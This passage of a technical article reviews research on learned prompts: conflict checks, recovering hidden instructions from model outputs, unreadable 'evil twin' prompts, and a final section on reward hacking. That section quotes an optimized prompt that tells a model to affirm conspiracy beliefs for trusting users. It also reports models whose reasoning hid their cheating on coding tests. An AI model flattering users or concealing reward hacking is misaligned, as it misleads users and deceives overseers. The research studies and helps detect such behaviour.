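| Rules grouped by topic | Yes | 13 | 5 |

Requiring a witness mainly reduced false alarms. Without one, a person had to read about 74 reports to find each valid conflict. With one, they had to read fewer than three. Most of the invalid reports described a tension that was already resolved by an exception, an example or a response compatible with both rules. The stricter method found five valid conflicts instead of three, but that difference is too small to show that it finds more in general. Nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains, so the experiment can't show how many either method missed.

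At least one of the five is debatable. It pairs a rule that the model may follow norms of politeness with a rule against flattery. The witness is a parent who has put a child at risk and asks for reassurance. But "may" only permits politeness, so a model that declines to reassure the parent breaks neither rule, and the pair is not an inconsistency by the definition above.

### Asking a model to proofread a learned prompt

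One way to check a learned prompt for conflicts is to ask a language model for a specific input to which two named rules both apply, and for the reason that no answer could satisfy both. This would be better than asking whether the prompt contradicts itself, because the results from the Model Spec suggest that the model would list apparent tensions, few or none of them real. Most learned prompts are short enough to check every pair of rules, since 30 rules make only 435 pairs. However, Xie and colleagues did not test their method on learned prompts, and eight of its 13 reports on the Model Spec were wrong.

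This method might catch the conflict in the Web of Lies prompt, which both permits and rules out the answer "unknown". Any puzzle that doesn't settle whether a character tells the truth would expose the conflict.

A search for conflicts will miss a false rule that contradicts no other rule. The same prompt's claim about definitive answers would still be false if the prompt never mentioned "unknown". Deleting the rule that permits "unknown" would remove the contradiction but make the prompt less accurate.

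### Building a test item from two rules

With a learned prompt, a witness can also serve as a test item. Suppose a prompt for sorting restaurant reviews contains these two rules:

- A: If the reviewer complains about the food, answer "negative".
- B: If the reviewer plans to come back, answer "positive".

A search could easily keep both, because few unhappy diners plan to return. The test consists of one review that meets both conditions, one that meets only the first, one that meets only the second, and one that meets neither.

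| Review | Rule A | Rule B | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was cold." | Applies | Does not apply | Negative |
| "We're coming back on Friday." | Does not apply | Applies | Positive |
| "The soup was cold, but we're coming back on Friday." | Applies | Applies | Negative and positive |
| "The soup was hot." | Does not apply | Does not apply | None stated |

The third review shows that the rules conflict, provided that the prompt allows only one label and no other sentence in it settles the case. An instruction to go by the reviewer's overall verdict might settle it.

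The first two reviews are controls. If the model gets one of them wrong, it has trouble with that rule even without a conflict, and its answer to the third review is little evidence of how it handles the conflict. If it gets both right, a tester can run the third review several times, then swap the order of the rules and run it again. If the answer switches between "negative" and "positive" when the order changes, it depends on the rules' position. If the answer stays the same, the tester can delete the rule the model seems to follow. If the answer then changes, it depended on that rule.

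None of this shows which answer is right, so the prompt's author has to decide, and can then add an exception to one of the rules. Neither rule covers the fourth review, so the problem there is a gap rather than a conflict.

### Rules with triggers, exceptions and a default

Some optimizers produce prompts in a format that makes these checks easier. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPO4SOP, which learns a rulebook for classifying documents. Each rule has a trigger, a list of exceptions and a label. For example, one rule for predicting whether a patient will return to hospital applies to cancer patients discharged while the disease is unstable or under intensive treatment. It excludes stable patients who have not started treatment. If no rule applies, the document gets a default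 label. If rules with different labels apply, a fixed order of priority determines the label.

The search treats two kinds of mistake separately. When a rule applies to a document it should not cover, the optimizer model writes an exception. When no rule applies and the default is wrong, it writes a new rule. The target model then tries each new rule alone on every validation document, and the program stores the results. Because each rule stands alone, the program can work out the score of any combination from the stored results, without running the model again. It looks for a small set $R$ with a high value of

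$$F(R)-\lambda\,\frac{|R|}{n},$$

where $F$ is the classification score, $n$ is the number of validation documents and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each extra rule. The same stored results show what would happen if one rule were missing, so an ablation costs nothing. This works only if the model applies each rule in a separate call. Once the whole rulebook is in a single prompt, the rules can interfere with one another, as they did in the family puzzles.

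The format did not reduce accuracy when GPT-4.1 Mini was the target model. The figures are macro-F1 scores, which weight every label equally.

| Method | Contracts | Paper acceptance | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step request | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.541 |
| GEPA | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.450 |
| SPO4SOP | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |

SPO4SOP clearly beat GEPA only on hospital readmission. With the much smaller Qwen3 4B, SPO4SOP's rulebooks scored lower than the step-by-step request on contracts and paper acceptance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model of that size is not equipped for this kind of optimization on such complex documents.

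The priority order settles conflicts without reporting them. In the restaurant example, if "negative" had priority over "positive", the third review would simply be labeled negative. With only two labels, a rule for the default label can never change the result, because the document would get that label anyway. If "positive" were the default, rule B would have no effect. An intention to return would count only if someone wrote it into rule A as an exception, where a reader could see it.

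There is less evidence that the target model bases its decisions on these rules when given all of them at once. Zhou and colleagues mapped the model's written reasoning on the hospital task and found a separate cluster for each rule, whereas the reasoning under other optimizers' prompts was diffuse. But reasoning that repeats a rule's wording would form a cluster even if the rule did not determine the label.

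### Rubrics that a person reviews

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) instead involves a person in the search. It helps social-media users build comment filters. Each prompt has a short description, a list of things to catch, a list of things not to catch, and four examples. The optimizer groups the filter's mistakes by their apparent cause and can only add or change an entry in one of the two lists. The user can choose which mistakes to fix, correct the model's explanation of a mistake, and select among the proposed edits. The filter judges every comment five times, and when a new filter is set up, the user labels the comments with split verdicts.

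In a lab study, 16 students compared Promptimizer with ProTeGi, an automatic textual-gradient optimizer, on comments they had labeled themselves. After three rounds of changes, the average F1 score was 0.756 with Promptimizer and 0.749 with ProTeGi. F1 can't be higher than the mean of precision and recall, and the reported precision and recall average about 0.66, so these F1 scores can't be ordinary averages over the same people. But accuracy, precision and recall were also nearly equal for the two methods, so performance was probably similar.

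All 16 participants preferred revising their filters with Promptimizer, though they found it mentally demanding. They rated its first prompts no easier to understand than the automatic ones. A significant difference appeared only after the revisions, by which time one participant's automatic prompt had become a long block of text padded with examples. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the filter. Wang and colleagues did not ask them to predict its decisions on new comments, which would have tested their understanding.

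Promptimizer does not check for conflicts, but its two lists narrow the search for them. A comment that matches an entry in each list may reveal a conflict, so a filter with three entries per list has only nine pairs to check. A user could write a comment for each pair and see whether the five verdicts differ.

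## Recovering an instruction that is known to have produced the data

The researchers who tested GPT-4 on invented languages knew the true grammar, so they could tell whether the model had stated a false rule or misapplied a true one. Someone who optimizes a prompt for an ordinary task has no known correct answer to compare it with. One way to create one is to give a model a hidden instruction, collect its output, and then use a search to try to recover the instruction from that output.

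*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tests whether an instruction to love a certain animal can be recovered from the output it produced, which consisted only of numbers. The paper's method, SALVE, produced a prompt that named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. OPRO, in which a language model proposes prompts after seeing how earlier ones scored, never named it. One of OPRO's prompts describes "a strict numeric puzzle solver", which is a sensible guess from the numbers but is unrelated to the instruction.

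### Rules that are visible in the examples

*iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment, used much easier rules. A typical task consisted of pairs of numbers with their sums, and the search had to find a description such as "Add the inputs". GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, read some of these examples and proposed short prompts, such as "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order". The program ranked each proposal by the probability that GPT-J assigned to the correct outputs when prompted with it. It then cut off the best proposals at random points, had GPT-J write new endings, and repeated the process.

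In *Explaining data patterns in natural language with language models*, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2023) counted a prompt as correct if it contained a keyword for the rule, such as "add" or "sum". By this measure, their search recovered 60% of the rules on ten arithmetic tasks, and 37% and 28% on two sets of language tasks. AutoPrompt, an older method that swaps individual tokens, recovered 13%, 7% and 8%. The keyword test is generous, as the paper's listed successes include "Create a function named 'sum", which names the operation but is a poor instruction for adding two numbers.

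The search could recover a rule only if GPT-J could apply it, because the ranking favored instructions that made the correct outputs more likely. The ranking also had to run without solved examples in the prompt. When Singh and colleagues included some, a recovery score with a maximum of 1 fell from 0.557 to 0.071 on the arithmetic tasks, probably because the examples already taught the task.

Even when the instruction that produced the data is known, it is not always the most effective prompt. On OPT, another model of about the same size, the true arithmetic instructions gave 12.7% accuracy and the recovered prompts gave 19.3%.

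### A love of cats in lists of numbers

A person can see the rule in a list of sums, but can't see the instruction behind the number lists in an experiment by Hu and colleagues. They gave Qwen2.5 7B a system prompt that begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time", then asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. After 796, 689, 494, for example, the model might write 873, 762, 654. They did the same for dogs, eagles and owls. Filtering out badly formatted replies left 10,000 request-reply pairs for each animal.

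In earlier research, a model instructed to favor a particular animal generated numbers. A second copy of the model, trained further on those numbers, can start to name the same animal as its favorite. This effect, called subliminal learning, suggests that the instruction leaves a statistical trace in the numbers, even though the animal never appears in them. Hu and colleagues instead kept the weights fixed and searched for the system prompt that best explained the data.

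### Why the true instruction should fit best

Let $s^*$ be the hidden system prompt, $x$ a request to continue some numbers, and $y$ the reply. The loss of a candidate prompt $s$ is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the replies when $s$ is its system prompt:

$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,s)\big].$$

A low loss means that the replies are likely under $s$. The argument that $s^*$ has the lowest loss takes four steps.

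1. Add and subtract $\log p(y\mid x,s^*)$ inside the brackets. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

2. The first part is the entropy $H$, which measures how unpredictable the replies are under the true prompt. It doesn't depend on $s$, so it is the same for every candidate.
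3. The second part is the KL divergence, the average amount by which replies drawn from one distribution have a higher log-probability under that distribution than under another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.
4. If $s=s^*$, the second part is zero. No other prompt can have a lower loss.

Suppose there is only one request with two possible replies, and the model gives them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 under the true prompt. The entropy is 0.611. A candidate prompt that makes both replies equally likely has a loss of 0.693, and the extra 0.082 is the KL divergence.

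This leaves open whether a different prompt could do equally well. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, with probability one, different prompts lead to different hidden states, the vectors a model computes while processing a text. Hu and colleagues extend the proof to the model's output probabilities, so only the true prompt reaches the minimum. The proof ignores the rounding that real computers do, but *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no two prompts with identical final states in large test sets on Llama 3 and Qwen models.

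The result concerns the exact minimum of an average over infinitely many replies. A search has only a finite sample, and it may stop at a prompt that fits almost as well but means something else. The number data also break one of the result's assumptions, because the model's default settings excluded unlikely tokens and discouraged repetition, and the filter changed the distribution further. Still, the true prompt had a lower loss than the prompts from any search method, as the theory predicts.

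### From a soft prompt to sentences

SALVE begins with a soft prompt, another name for the continuous prompts described earlier, and turns it into text.

1. Gradient descent adjusts 128 vectors in the position of the system prompt until the number sequences become as likely as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. With these vectors in place, the program asks the model to repeat its system prompt. One of the four requests is "Reply with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else."
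3. The program samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts, which all start out empty. It then uses each of the 64 extended drafts as an ordinary text prompt, without the vectors, and measures the loss on 256 training examples.
4. It keeps the four drafts with the lowest loss and repeats step 3, usually for 12 rounds. The result is the best draft from any round.

The third step is necessary because the model often answers with a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant". It also addresses the problem that Khashabi and colleagues found with continuous prompts, whose closest words can be about almost anything. SALVE tests whether the model's description of the vectors itself makes the data more likely, instead of assuming that the description is right.

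Hu and colleagues compared SALVE with several other searches, running each five times per animal. OPRO used GPT-5.4-mini to propose 400 prompts per run. GCG replaces one token at a time, using gradients to find promising replacements, and GBDA learns a probability for every token at every position. LARGO, which SALVE builds on, also asks the model to put a soft prompt into words, but it takes only one answer per round and uses it to initialize the next soft prompt.

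| Prompt or method | Loss on held-out data | Runs that named the animal | Replies that gave the animal as favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| Empty prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |

The last column shows how the model answered questions about its favorite animal with the recovered text as its system prompt. These answers are better evidence than whether the text contains a particular word, since a prompt could mention cats in passing.

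SALVE's best prompt for the cat data describes an assistant with "a profound love for cats". This identifies the right cause, but the prompt also calls the assistant knowledgeable, which isn't in the true prompt. A simpler version of SALVE, which samples many complete descriptions and keeps the best, also named the animal in 18 runs. SALVE's sentence-by-sentence search therefore made little difference here, though it found more interpretable prompts on harder data.

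### Plausible text that fits worse than nothing

OPRO's prompts are easy to read, and some describe the data fairly well. The cat prompt describes a puzzle solver that returns only numbers and keeps the user's punctuation, as the replies in the data do. Yet OPRO's average loss was higher than an empty prompt's for all four animals. The eagle prompt specifies continuations that are "neat, compact, and mildly patterned". Qwen had received no such instruction, and following it would probably make the actual replies less likely.

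By contrast, GBDA's strings fit the data much better than an empty prompt, closing 63% of the gap between its loss and the true prompt's, but they are gibberish and hardly affected the model's favorite animal. The best string for cats contains "Animals", "likes" and "loving" among fragments of code and unrelated words. These words hint at the answer to someone who already knows it, but a reader could not have worked out from the string that the animal was a cat.

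The prompt from LARGO's best run on the owl data would be more misleading to a reader. It described an enthusiast who admires "Bumblebee like birds". LARGO's five prompts for that data had an average loss of 0.452, compared with 0.529 for an empty prompt, yet none named owls. A reader who didn't know the hidden instruction might mistake a fluent prompt that fits the data this well for the explanation.

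The loss is useful but can't identify a true explanation by itself. LARGO and GBDA had almost the same average loss, although LARGO named the animal in seven runs and GBDA in none.

### When the examples reveal the instruction

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an instruction whose effects are easy to see. They told the model to use only numbers made up of the digits 6 and 7, so its replies looked like 766, 777, 666. This time OPRO recovered the instruction in all five runs, and 95% of the numbers the model wrote under the recovered prompts followed it.

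| Prompt or method | Loss on held-out data | Runs that named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.138 | – |
| Empty prompt | 1.252 | – |
| OPRO | 0.429 | 5 of 5 |
| GCG | 0.334 | 4 of 5 |
| LARGO | 0.259 | 5 of 5 |
| SALVE | 0.208 | 5 of 5 |

The control shows that OPRO's setup can recover an instruction from number sequences. It doesn't isolate the effect of visibility, however, because the visible instruction also has a much stronger effect on the data. The true prompt lowers the loss by 1.114 in the control and by only 0.113 with the animals.

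For OPRO, visibility is still the more likely explanation. If GPT-5.4-mini had proposed a love of cats even once, that prompt would almost certainly have scored far above the others. But it had no reason to propose one, either from the numbers or from the scores of prompts about puzzles. Hu and colleagues note earlier evidence that language models can't identify the animal by inspecting such data. They do not report results with a stronger optimizer model, which might find patterns that GPT-5.4-mini missed.

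An optimizer model bases its proposed instructions on patterns it can detect in the examples, and the selection step can only choose among those proposals. If the real cause isn't visible, the model still produces an instruction, which is likely to describe the format or give standard advice. This also applies to GEPA, though its feedback can make more causes visible.

Even the successful prompts include details that the optimizer model picked up from the examples. OPRO's best prompt in the control specifies "3-digit numbers built only from 6s and 7s", but the true instruction doesn't mention the number of digits. The example that Hu and colleagues print has three-digit numbers, but the three-digit limit comes from the user's request. A search based on examples can't easily distinguish a feature that the hidden instruction caused from one that was there anyway.

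### Evil twins

Other prompts besides GBDA's strings also work without being readable. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, also looked for the prompt that makes a set of outputs most likely. They sampled 100 replies from the model Vicuna 7B to each of 100 ordinary prompts. They then had GPT-4 guess each prompt from its replies, and used GCG to search for a prompt token by token.

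One of the true prompts was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", is close in meaning but had a KL divergence of 16.3 from the true prompt, while a garbled string ending in "of stars efect" had a divergence of only 4.4. GCG improved the fit in 92% of cases when it started from GPT-4's guess, and did about as well as GPT-4 when it started from arbitrary tokens.

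The KL divergence therefore doesn't measure closeness in meaning. A question and a command about the same subject may produce replies with different openings or lengths, and a garbled string can match those details better than a good paraphrase. GPT-4's guess would still be more useful to someone who wanted to know what the prompt meant.

Adding a penalty for unnatural text made Melamed and colleagues' prompts less strange but also worse at reproducing the replies. Readable prompts can still fit well, though. The true prompts are readable and fitted better than nearly all the others, and SALVE's readable prompts fitted the number data better than any of the gibberish. A search that changes tokens separately has trouble reaching such prompts because most of the texts between two sensible sentences are nonsense.

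The garbled prompts also transferred to other models. For 13 of 14 models, all except Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 gave more than half of the replies the highest of three ratings. This may be partly because the prompts started from GPT-4's readable guesses and kept some of their words. For example, the garbled version of a question about gardening still contains "aerate soil".

### How unreadable the strings really are

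Later work found more meaning in such strings than their appearance suggests. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 strings of ten tokens, each of which made the model Pythia 6.9B produce a particular continuation. They removed tokens as long as the continuation stayed the same, and shortened 73% of the strings this way. The search that produced the strings had to fill all ten positions, so some of the tokens were probably just filler.

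The last token mattered most and often connected naturally to what followed. One string contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends in "they", and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues." Other tokens act as keywords that only a related word can replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Others are fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace but which can't be removed.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also marked the tokens that looked important to them. The marked tokens had a median of two possible replacements, compared with 15 for the rest, so their judgments were informative. But they made these judgments after seeing the continuation. Someone checking a learned prompt before using it has to predict its effect, which is much harder than explaining it afterwards.

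The evidence is mixed on whether garbled prompts contain many filler tokens. Melamed and colleagues found that replacing single tokens with a marker for an unknown word changed the model's output more in garbled prompts than in ordinary ones, so few of the garbled prompts' tokens seemed dispensable. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements and found that, for 76% of tokens, at least one left the output unchanged. Both findings can be true, because the marker is an unusual input that may disrupt the output.

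Similar output is weak evidence that an unreadable prompt works for the same reason as a readable one, because the model may process the two differently. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that machine-generated and human-written prompts activate different units in a model even when the outputs are similar. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained simple classifiers that distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, using only a small part of the model's internal activity.

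### Adding a preference for readable questions

Nando Tezoh and colleagues trace unreadable prompts to a missing term in the search. To find a question $q$ that leads to an answer $a$, most methods look for the $q$ that maximizes $P(a\mid q)$. This treats every string as equally plausible beforehand. Bayes' rule instead gives

$$P(q\mid a)\propto P(a\mid q)\,P(q),$$

where $P(q)$ is the probability that the language model would write $q$ in the first place. Gibberish has a very low $P(q)$, so it has to make the answer far more likely to compete with an ordinary question.

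Their method, BayesPrompt, draws samples from this distribution. A model trained to write text backwards first turns the answer into a rough question. BayesPrompt then proposes replacing, inserting or deleting tokens, and accepts each change with a probability that depends mainly on how it affects the product. In a test on 371 questions with Llama 3.2 1B, a language model rated BayesPrompt's question the most plausible of four in 329 cases. Llama assigned the answer a slightly lower probability with BayesPrompt's question than with the true one.

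Some readable questions did not match the true ones. The true question for "Roger Federer" was who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles, but BayesPrompt produced a question about the winner of an award for the best men's player in 2018. In another case, the true question was who the youngest Formula 1 champion was, but the recovered text was "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", which is ungrammatical and a different question.

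A better search can't remove this ambiguity, because thousands of questions have "Roger Federer" as their answer. With so little evidence, $P(q)$ strongly influences which question the method returns. The 10,000 replies in the animal experiment contain much more information about their source. *PTP* (2026) treats the ambiguity as useful. It trains a model to reconstruct prompts from responses, and the model can return the exact original along with several plausible alternatives.

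### Data that no single prompt produced

Hu and colleagues also tested SALVE on data produced without a hidden prompt. They gave a model its preference for an animal by steering, which means adding a learned vector to its internal activity while it writes. Only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, such a prompt was among the candidates, but the search returned a different one because it fitted the numbers better.

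Even 22 is a generous count, because any mention of the animal counted. One recovered prompt is a questionnaire about whether dogs should be neutered, and another contains a long, repetitive list of eagles, falcons and hawks. A reader could not learn from either prompt that the model had a favorite animal.

Recovered prompts can also mix a true cause with an invented one. In a further experiment, a program selected 25,000 pairs of responses whose preference labels agreed with an instruction to flatter the user. SALVE's prompt for one model included a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". The promise reflects the selection, but nothing in the instruction explains the warning.

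Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights and traits that can be described in one sentence. SALVE also needs access to the weights, so a developer can't run it on a model available only through an interface. The results show that recovery is possible under favorable conditions, but not how often it would succeed with a long list of instructions or a much larger model.

On an ordinary task, people or the facts determine the correct answers, and no system prompt produced them. If $r(\cdot\mid x)$ is the distribution of correct answers, the loss becomes

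$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(r(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(r(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

Usually no prompt makes the second part zero. The best prompt is the text that brings this particular model closest to the correct answers, and that text need not be true. A false rule can do this if it offsets one of the model's weaknesses, as the ban on "unknown" apparently did on the logic puzzles.

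Most prompt optimizers count correct answers instead of measuring this loss, and a count retains much less information about each output. On 24 right-or-wrong items, for instance, a prompt can get only 25 different scores. Many prompts will tie, including some that give different explanations, and the score gives no reason to prefer the true one.

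## Prompts that state a reward hack in plain words

OPRO never named the animal in the hidden instruction, because nothing in the number lists pointed to one. A flaw in a scoring rule is often easier to find, since the optimizer model's input shows which answers scored well. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately exploitable rewards. Most prompts that led a model to exploit the reward frequently also described the exploit. Models trained by reinforcement learning that exploited the reward about as often mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the description from a prompt reduced the hacking, but leftover phrases sometimes still caused some.

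### Why a learned hack should be in the text

Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in its weights, which people can't read. Developers who want to catch reward hacking therefore often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll give several reasons why this can fail. Some models answer without any written reasoning, and others could drift into reasoning that nobody understands. A model also doesn't have to write down a decision it can make in a single pass through its network. Cheating on a programming task usually takes planning, which tends to show in the reasoning, but agreeing with a user takes none. The reasoning also covers only the task at hand, so a strategy for rare inputs may not appear until such an input comes up. Even a developer who finds a hack this way can't directly edit it out of the weights.

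A prompt search seems to avoid these problems. Because the model's weights are frozen, whatever the search learns has to be in the text. A reader can find a hack there only if the optimizer model also describes it plainly. That seems likely, since plain instructions are the easiest way to get a language model to do something, and nothing rewards the optimizer model for disguising them.

Biddulph and Carroll present the conclusion as an intuition. They call methods "legible learning" if the methods store what they learn in a form people can read. They expect the same benefit from optimizing scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model one or more times to complete a task.

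However, plain description is only an expectation about how language models write, and some of the unrelated prompts lacked it. The experiments therefore have to show how often a hack appears in the text and whether removing that text removes the hack.

### Three flawed rewards

The reward in each setting differs from what a developer would want. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, separates the two with a pair of averages. Adapted to prompts, they are

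$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)],\qquad \hat J(p)=\mathbb{E}\,[\hat R(x,y)],$$

where $y$ is the model's answer to task $x$ under prompt $p$, $R$ is the true reward for doing the task as intended, and $\hat R$ is the proxy reward that the optimizer actually receives. A rise in $\hat J$ together with a fall in $J$ is a clear sign of trouble. Wahi adds that hacking can also raise the proxy while leaving the quality of the work unchanged.

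| Setting | The task | What the proxy reward favors |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and otherwise answering correctly |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Replying to simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with skeptical ones |
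| Word Chain | Linking words through common phrases, then criticizing the links | Claiming confidently that every link is valid |

In the flattery setting, the model can tell trusting users from skeptical ones by "memories" of their past conversations. Trusting users followed AI advice without question, while skeptical users checked it. The setting imitates how training on user feedback can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear.

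Biddulph and Carroll use a word-chain task to show how training could make a model overconfident. A chain might run from ROCK to ROLL to DICE, by way of "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". The language model that grades the chain also reads the first model's criticism of its own work. If the first model honestly says that a link is weak, the grader can reject the link because of that remark, so the first model does better by praising its work.

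### Comparing prompts with written reasoning

Biddulph and Carroll compared models across a range of hacking rates, because a model that almost never hacks has little hacking to mention. For GEPA, they checked whether the learned prompt described the hacking strategy, and for reinforcement learning, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. GEPA prompts that induced frequent hacking described the strategy "in a significant majority of cases", while models trained by reinforcement learning that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently. The difference was in the same direction in all three settings.

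In the flattery setting, models trained by reinforcement learning only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's idea, and very rarely wrote that they treated users differently depending on how much those users trusted AI. With GEPA, by contrast, both the prompt and the reasoning of the model that received it explained the strategy clearly.

Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which a model can hack without reasoning about it, where they expected prompts to have the greatest advantage. Prompts and reasoning also have different functions. A prompt has to make an unchanged model hack, and describing the hack is an obvious way to do that, whereas a model with altered weights will hack whatever its reasoning contains. This difference makes prompts more useful to a person who wants to find the hack, but it also makes the overall direction of the result unsurprising.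 The minority of prompts that induced frequent hacking without describing it are the most informative, because they show that a strategy doesn't have to be in the text.

A model's written reasoning can also hide reward hacking on programming tasks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models by reinforcement learning with system prompts that described three ways to cheat and ranged from requesting the cheating to forbidding it. Forbidding it delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it, and under those prompts the models' reasoning often hid or disguised the cheating. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, could still identify the tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

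In a second experiment, the models learned about the testing environment from documents in their earlier training, and the system prompt didn't mention reward hacking. They still cheated, and their reasoning could fail to reveal it even though the training did not reward concealment. Both experiments also show that the argument for readable prompts depends heavily on frozen weights. If a developer trains the model further, its behavior can depart from the prompt, so a prompt that bans hacking doesn't guarantee that the model won't hack.

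### The decision rule in the flattery prompt

One of the prompts GEPA produced for the flattery setting tells the model to match "Expert" performance and "maximize reward" by writing in a style that "pivots entirely based on the user's history of trust or skepticism". The prompt then describes two kinds of user and a different response for each. The last two columns of the table show what remained after Biddulph and Carroll first shortened the prompt and then removed the hack.

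| Part of the rule | For a skeptical user | For a trusting user | Kept when shortened? | Kept after the hack was removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to recognize the user | "cross-checks facts" | "blind trust" | Yes | No |
| Stance | "DEBUNK" | "VALIDATE" | No | No |
| Opening | "There is no scientific evidence..." | "Yes, credible evidence supports..." | Yes | Skeptical version only |
| What to cite | Psychology, neuroscience, stress, fatigue | Covert surveillance, embedded technology, quantum mechanics, energy | Yes | Skeptical version only |
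| Advice | "Seek therapy" | "Use encryption/shielding" | Yes | Skeptical version only |

Anyone who reads this prompt can see what the reward favors, although it doesn't label the behavior as flattery or a hack. It assigns each kind of user a "reality", science for the skeptic and "Conspiracy/Magic" for the believer, and describes the believer's suspicion as "objectively true". The rule describes the scoring accurately but is false as a claim about the world, and the reader has to recognize that acting on it would be harmful. That is easy with a prompt that supports delusions but could be much harder with a less obvious exploit. Biddulph and Carroll also built the flaw themselves, so they knew what to look for.

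The prompts in this setting also revealed a more benign part of the reward. They often told the model to refer skeptical users to mental-health professionals, and the reward for those users did require the response to suggest talking to a human. The optimizer model had found this criterion but stated it too narrowly, since suggesting a friend or relative would presumably also have counted.

### Removing text that earns no reward

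A description of a hack can be hard to spot in a learned prompt, which often contains pages of harmless advice. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic method that removes the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to reward. In the flattery prompt, it removed the rules against section headings, the instruction to use heavy bold type, the wording of the greeting and the sample answers. The full prompt had described bold type as part of the style that maximizes reward, but the model could apparently get as much reward without it.

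These style rules probably came from another model. In some experiments, Biddulph and Carroll showed GEPA responses from a "teacher" model they had trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. The "Expert" in the prompt seems to be this teacher. If so, the optimizer model copied the teacher's formatting habits along with its strategy, much as OPRO copied the three-digit limit from the user's request.

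Shortening also removed the explicit stances, "DEBUNK" and "VALIDATE", which were the bluntest statements of the hack in the prompt. They were redundant because the prescribed openings already indicate which side to take. The shortened prompt also has a new heading and joins instructions from separate parts of the original, so it is more than a selection of the original sentences.

The remaining text is easier to read, and each line is more likely to have affected the score. But the method keeps any text that earns the proxy reward, so it removes filler without distinguishing legitimate strategies from hacks.

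### Removing the sentences that describe the hack

Biddulph and Carroll call their other intervention sanitization. A language model reads the learned prompt, deletes any instructions it finds that exploit the reward, and leaves the rest in place. The researchers then run the target model with the edited prompt and measure the proxy reward, the true reward and the hacking rate again.

Biddulph and Carroll report that removing the misaligned instructions generally lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate and raised the true reward. In the flattery setting, it stopped the hacking. This is good evidence that the instructions were faithful, because the target model hacked less without them. Biddulph and Carroll add in their abstract that the edited prompts preserve legitimate performance gains.

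A rise in true reward is not enough to establish that last claim. In an invented example, 50 of 100 exam questions have a misleading hint, and the model picks the suggested wrong answer only when it follows the hint.

| Prompt | Hints followed | Correct answers ($J$) | Rewarded answers ($\hat J$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0 of 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Learned | 50 of 50 | 42 | 92 |
| Learned, with the hack removed | 0 of 50 | 84 | 42 |

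Removing the hack doubles the number of correct answers, from 42 to 84, almost entirely because the model no longer follows the hints. The legitimate gain is four answers, since the seed prompt gets 80 correct. If the rest of the learned prompt had been useless, removing the hack would still have raised the number of correct answers from 40 to 80. The seed is therefore the right baseline for judging whether the learned prompt contained anything worth keeping.

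Sanitizing the shortened flattery prompt leaves only two instructions. The first tells the model that there is "no scientific evidence" and that it should cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue. The second is to make recommendations that "sound professional", such as seeking therapy. Biddulph and Carroll offer this version as an illustration. In their experiments, they did not both shorten and sanitize the same prompt.

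A prompt can still be unfit for wider use after a hack is removed. The two remaining instructions no longer separate trusting users from skeptical ones, but they tell the model to contradict everyone. That suits a setting where every user brings a false or speculative idea, but elsewhere the model might tell someone who correctly suspects a gas leak that stress is to blame. The ban on "unknown" in the logic puzzles had a similar weakness because it helped only with a particular mix of items.

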